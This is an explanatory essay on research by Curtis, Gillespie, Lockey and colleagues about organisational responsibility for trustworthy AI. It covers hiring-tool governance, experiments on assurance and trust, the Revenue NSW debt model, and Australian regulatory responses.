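Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022), in *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, argue that five conditions together raise the risk of AI harming society:

- the powerful, invisible nature of AI
- low public awareness and AI literacy
- rapid deployment at scale
- insufficient regulation
- the gap between the principles of trustworthy AI and what organisations do in practice

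They do not rank the conditions, because each makes the others worse. A job applicant who does not know that software screened her CV cannot complain about its mistake, so the employer may never discover it. If a thousand employers use the same software, the mistake affects applicants to all of them. Many people are similarly unaware when they encounter AI. In the team's five-country survey, 75% of respondents used social media, but only 41% knew that it uses AI.

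About 95% of respondents also said that principles such as privacy, fairness and human oversight were important to their trust in AI. Many organisations have endorsed such principles without knowing how to carry them out. Curtis and colleagues consider this dangerous because a published ethics framework suggests that someone is managing the risks when often nobody is.

Curtis and her colleagues focus on the organisations that deploy AI partly because education and law have limits. Education helps people ask better questions, but it does not let them inspect a system. Legislators rarely keep up with the technology, unusual situations are hard to write rules for, and national laws have limited reach over systems that operate across borders. Organisations develop and run almost all AI systems, so they are best placed to catch an error before it hurts anyone.

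Curtis and her colleagues want governments to give organisations a reason beyond goodwill to act. They point to the European Union's plan to keep high-risk systems off its market until the organisations behind them show that they meet its requirements. They also compare AI with environmental and social issues, on which organisations already have to report.

### Can deployers fix what they did not build?

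The 2022 paper often treats developing and deploying AI as if the same organisation did both. But an employer that rents a screening tool usually cannot retrain it or see what data the supplier trained it on. This dependence on suppliers has grown since 2022 because many products now run on general-purpose models from a handful of companies.

However, a good system can still do harm if an organisation uses it badly. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper, argues that a well-trained surgeon using a perfectly designed model can still injure a patient if the hospital lacks proper oversight. The organisation decides whether to use AI, what data to give it, whether staff may overrule it, and how to handle complaints.

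An organisation can also refuse to buy an AI system without evidence that it works. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* gives employers examples of evidence they should accept for a supplier's claims. But refusal only puts pressure on a supplier that needs the sale, so a café hiring two people cannot insist on seeing bias tests the way a large government department might.

Small employers also have too few applicants to detect a bias, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to look for a fault that the supplier could find once. It is therefore reasonable to hold deployers responsible for how they use AI, but not for faults that only the developer can see. This makes the law more important, because requiring developers to disclose their test results would give small deployers information they have no power to demand.

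### The 2020 model and a hiring tool

The team had already written a practical guide for organisations, *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020). Its model has six dimensions, divided into 22 more specific concerns. Three of the five authors worked for KPMG, which sells advice on the subject. The table shows how an employer might apply the model to a tool that ranks job applicants.

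| Dimension | What the model calls for | What the employer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational alignment | A use of AI that fits the organisation's values, and clear accountability | Check the tool against its commitments on diversity, and name an executive who can switch it off |
| Data | Suitable data from known sources | Ask the supplier whose past applications the tool learned from |
| Algorithms | Testing before use, monitoring afterwards, and records that allow staff to reproduce a result | Try the tool on old applications, and keep a log of its rankings |
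| Security | Protection against attacks, leaks and the re-identification of anonymous data | Limit who can open the CVs, and delete them when no longer needed |
| Legal | Compliance with rules on AI, privacy and business conduct | Assess the effect on applicants' privacy before buying the tool |
| Ethics | Fairness, explanation, human oversight and a way to challenge results | Tell applicants about the tool, compare its results for different groups, and have a person review disputed rejections |

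No single executive or department can do all this. Senior leaders decide what the AI is for and who is accountable for it, technical staff test it, and lawyers and personnel managers check its effects on people. Gillespie and colleagues also recommend a governance board with members from across the organisation, like the council that approves high-risk AI at Mastercard. They want stricter checks for riskier systems, so a hiring tool would need more scrutiny than a spam filter.

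They mention a large technology company that abandoned its recruitment system after the system learned to favour men for technical jobs. The monitoring they recommend could catch such a fault early. Suppose 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications apply, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The difference between 30% and 15% is too large to put down to chance, though it does not prove discrimination. The employer should stop using the tool until someone can explain the gap, but an employer that rented the tool probably cannot repair it.

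The model is better as a checklist than as a standard because it does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or how accurate a system must be. Gillespie and colleagues also do not test whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures. They acknowledge that some practices conflict. For example, publishing details of how an algorithm works helps applicants understand it but also helps attackers.

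In her foreword, KPMG Australia's chairman recommends the approach partly as a way to manage reputational risk. But an employer concerned only about its reputation has little reason to look for a bias that nobody outside has noticed. *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (King's College London, 2026) describes research on how 41 technology experts, personnel managers, AI companies and advisers talk about hiring tools. The researchers found that employers may be mistaking risk management for fairness.

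### Do assurance mechanisms raise trust?

Assurance mechanisms, such as ethics reviews and certificates, are steps an organisation takes to show that it uses AI responsibly. In the 2023 report, 75% of respondents said such measures would make them more willing to trust AI. The figure ranged from 80% for monitoring a system's accuracy to 68% for an AI ethics certificate.

Respondents give up nothing by saying that a safeguard would reassure them, so their answers are better evidence of which measures people like than of how much trust the measures would create.

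The team tested the effect more directly in two experiments on job screening, reported in *Necessary but not Sufficient* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper that Curtis co-wrote. The first compared 267 people's reactions to an AI tool for screening applicants. Those who were told that an ethical review board governed the tool trusted and accepted it more than those who were told nothing about a review.

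The second experiment, with 653 people, broadly confirmed this result and also tested human oversight of the tool's output. Ethical review and human oversight together raised trust and acceptance, but human oversight alone did not. Average trust remained low even with assurances.

Participants nevertheless said in their comments that human oversight was important. What people say they need to trust AI can therefore differ from what changes their trust, which is a reason for caution about the 75% in the 2023 report. Participants may have doubted that a busy recruiter would really check the tool's work, or expected the recruiter to be biased too.

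The experiments are good evidence that describing an ethics board can raise trust in a hiring tool. They do not show that assurance is "necessary", the word used in the paper's title, because some people may trust a tool without it. They also measured reactions to a description, so an employer might gain the same trust by describing a board that never meets, and that trust would be misplaced.

Job applicants may also trust an employer's assurances about its AI tool less than a review by someone else. *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, from the University of Kansas, describes a separate experiment with nearly 250 people. The university's researchers advise hiring managers not to try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe them and may resent it.

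### A government agency that won acceptance

The team has also studied an AI system in everyday use at Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026, *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*).

Revenue NSW had automated its orders to take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, although only 2% of them succeeded. Many were against people who could not afford to pay, and complaints surged. The state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies, found that removing human judgement from the process was unlawful.

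In 2018 the agency introduced a machine learning model that estimates how closely each debtor resembles people already known to be vulnerable. The model uses more than 20 characteristics, such as age, address and the amount owed, and removes people who are probably vulnerable from the list for automatic orders. A case worker then contacts them and may offer an alternative to payment, such as an education or drug rehabilitation programme. Staff can overrule the model.

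Smith and colleagues attribute its acceptance to six things the agency did:

- It used AI to help the people affected.
- It was open about its failings and asked critics for advice.
- It combined the knowledge of data scientists, case workers and lawyers.
- It tested the model thoroughly and kept monitoring it.
- It left the important decisions to people.
- It made sure that the law and its own governance supported the system.

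Complaints fell by 87%. The Ombudsman credited the model and ended his investigation. But the researchers did not question the debtors, so they had no direct measure of public trust. The agency had also made other changes, including a protected minimum balance in each account. Debtors have less to complain about when the agency leaves their accounts alone, whether or not they trust its AI.

Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate. The agency had identified about 46,000 of its more than 3 million customers as vulnerable, or roughly 1.5%. If the 96% is the share of all customers that the model classified correctly, a model that classified no one as vulnerable would have scored higher, at about 98.5%. The share of vulnerable people the model correctly identifies would be a more useful figure.

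Smith and colleagues write that the agency designed the system so that errors in either direction would not disadvantage anyone. This is true compared with the old process, but a vulnerable person whom the model misses can still face an order, although the minimum balance reduces the harm.

The researchers contrast the case with Robodebt, a federal scheme that automatically sent debt notices, some of them wrong, to people who had received welfare payments. It aimed to recover money, its managers dismissed criticism, and staff had instructions to accept its calculations. The government later had to abandon the scheme because it was unlawful. The Revenue NSW model could only spare people from a penalty. One official told the researchers that winning support would have been "a completely different story" if the agency had built a model to choose whom to pursue.

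This limits what other deployers can learn from the case. An employer cannot design a hiring tool that only helps people, because shortlisting one applicant takes a place from another. Revenue NSW also built its model in-house. Its developers chose a method whose decisions they could trace, and they regularly retrained a second version in the background, which replaced the first only after checks. An employer that rents its software can do neither.

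### Advice to governments

The team advises governments to strengthen the law, provide independent oversight, work with institutions that people trust, and educate the public about AI.

In *Regulation is key to responsible AI, but what might this look like?*, Curtis and Lockey (2023) recommended risk-based regulation like the EU's AI Act as "a good place to start". Such a law would ban a few uses of AI and set the strictest requirements for uses such as policing and critical infrastructure. Writing for Australian regulators, they reported that 72% of Australians wanted an independent AI regulator. They also supported a broader definition of personal information in Australia's Privacy Act.

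Curtis and Lockey cite a New York City law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not been audited for bias. Such a law could help organisations that cannot inspect the AI tools they buy, because it gives suppliers who want to sell to employers in the city a reason to cooperate with auditors.

The advice to work with trusted institutions follows from the surveys' finding that people have more confidence in universities than in companies or governments. A university could review a public agency's AI system or help design it, which would be useful if the university could also publish criticism. If it only lent its name, the public would have more reason to trust a system that was no better.

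Curtis and her colleagues support public education about AI because people who understand it can take part in decisions about it and question how organisations use it. This reason holds whether or not education raises trust. In the 2023 report, Finns were more likely than people in other Western countries to say they understood AI, yet they were the least willing to trust it. In the team's models of what drives trust, knowledge was only a weak predictor. Curtis and her colleagues suggest starting with technologies that people use without recognising the AI in them, such as social media. In the five-country survey, 82% of respondents wanted to learn more about AI.

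### Curtis's proposal for AI rights

In her *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which she wrote alone, Curtis went beyond the joint recommendations. She proposed a "dual approach" in which Australia would regulate AI and also draw up a statement of people's rights in consultation with the public. She worried that separate regulations could become fragmented and might not be enough. She also argued that naming a right makes it easier for people to demand it.

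Curtis suggested that people should have the right to be free from undue surveillance and from manipulation by AI, to control the use of their own image and voice, and to have trustworthy information. At work, they would have a right to an explanation of how AI systems make decisions about hiring, promotion and performance, to protection against discrimination, and to opportunities to retrain.

These rights would address a weakness in the argument for relying on deployers. Under a voluntary system, a rejected job applicant depends on the employer's willingness to explain and correct its decision. An enforceable right would let her demand an explanation from a reluctant employer.

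Curtis's proposed rights would depend heavily on enforcement, but she modelled them on the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Australia's AI Ethics Framework, neither of which is legally binding. She proposed that people whose likeness is used without consent be able to take legal action and have the content removed, but she gave no specific remedy for most of the other rights. The right to trustworthy information would be especially hard to enforce, because no developer can yet guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a false statement. A requirement to label synthetic videos would be easier to enforce, since courts can decide whether a company complied.

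### What Australia did with the advice

On 1 June 2023 the Australian government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The law firm Cornwalls wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the paper was meant to identify gaps in existing governance and possible further measures, and that the government invited answers to 20 questions. iTnews reported in *What AI regulation might look like in Australia* that the country had no AI-specific regulation at the time and relied on general laws such as those on privacy, consumer protection and copyright.

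The University of Queensland reports that the discussion paper cited Curtis's work, and KPMG referred to the joint research in its submission to the consultation. The citation is evidence that officials knew of the work, but not that it changed their decisions.

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2024), to which Curtis had made her submission, recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI across the economy. It also recommended that the definition of high risk include AI that affects people's rights at work. Both are close to what Curtis had asked for, but other contributors to the inquiry had asked for similar things.

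The government had itself proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in September 2024, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, with support from a new AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government (2026) responded to the Senate inquiry in March 2026, under the headings of capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe.

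From 10 December 2026, under amendments that parliament passed in 2024, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. A job applicant could then find out that an employer uses such a program, but she would not learn why she was rejected, which is the explanation Curtis wants workers to have.
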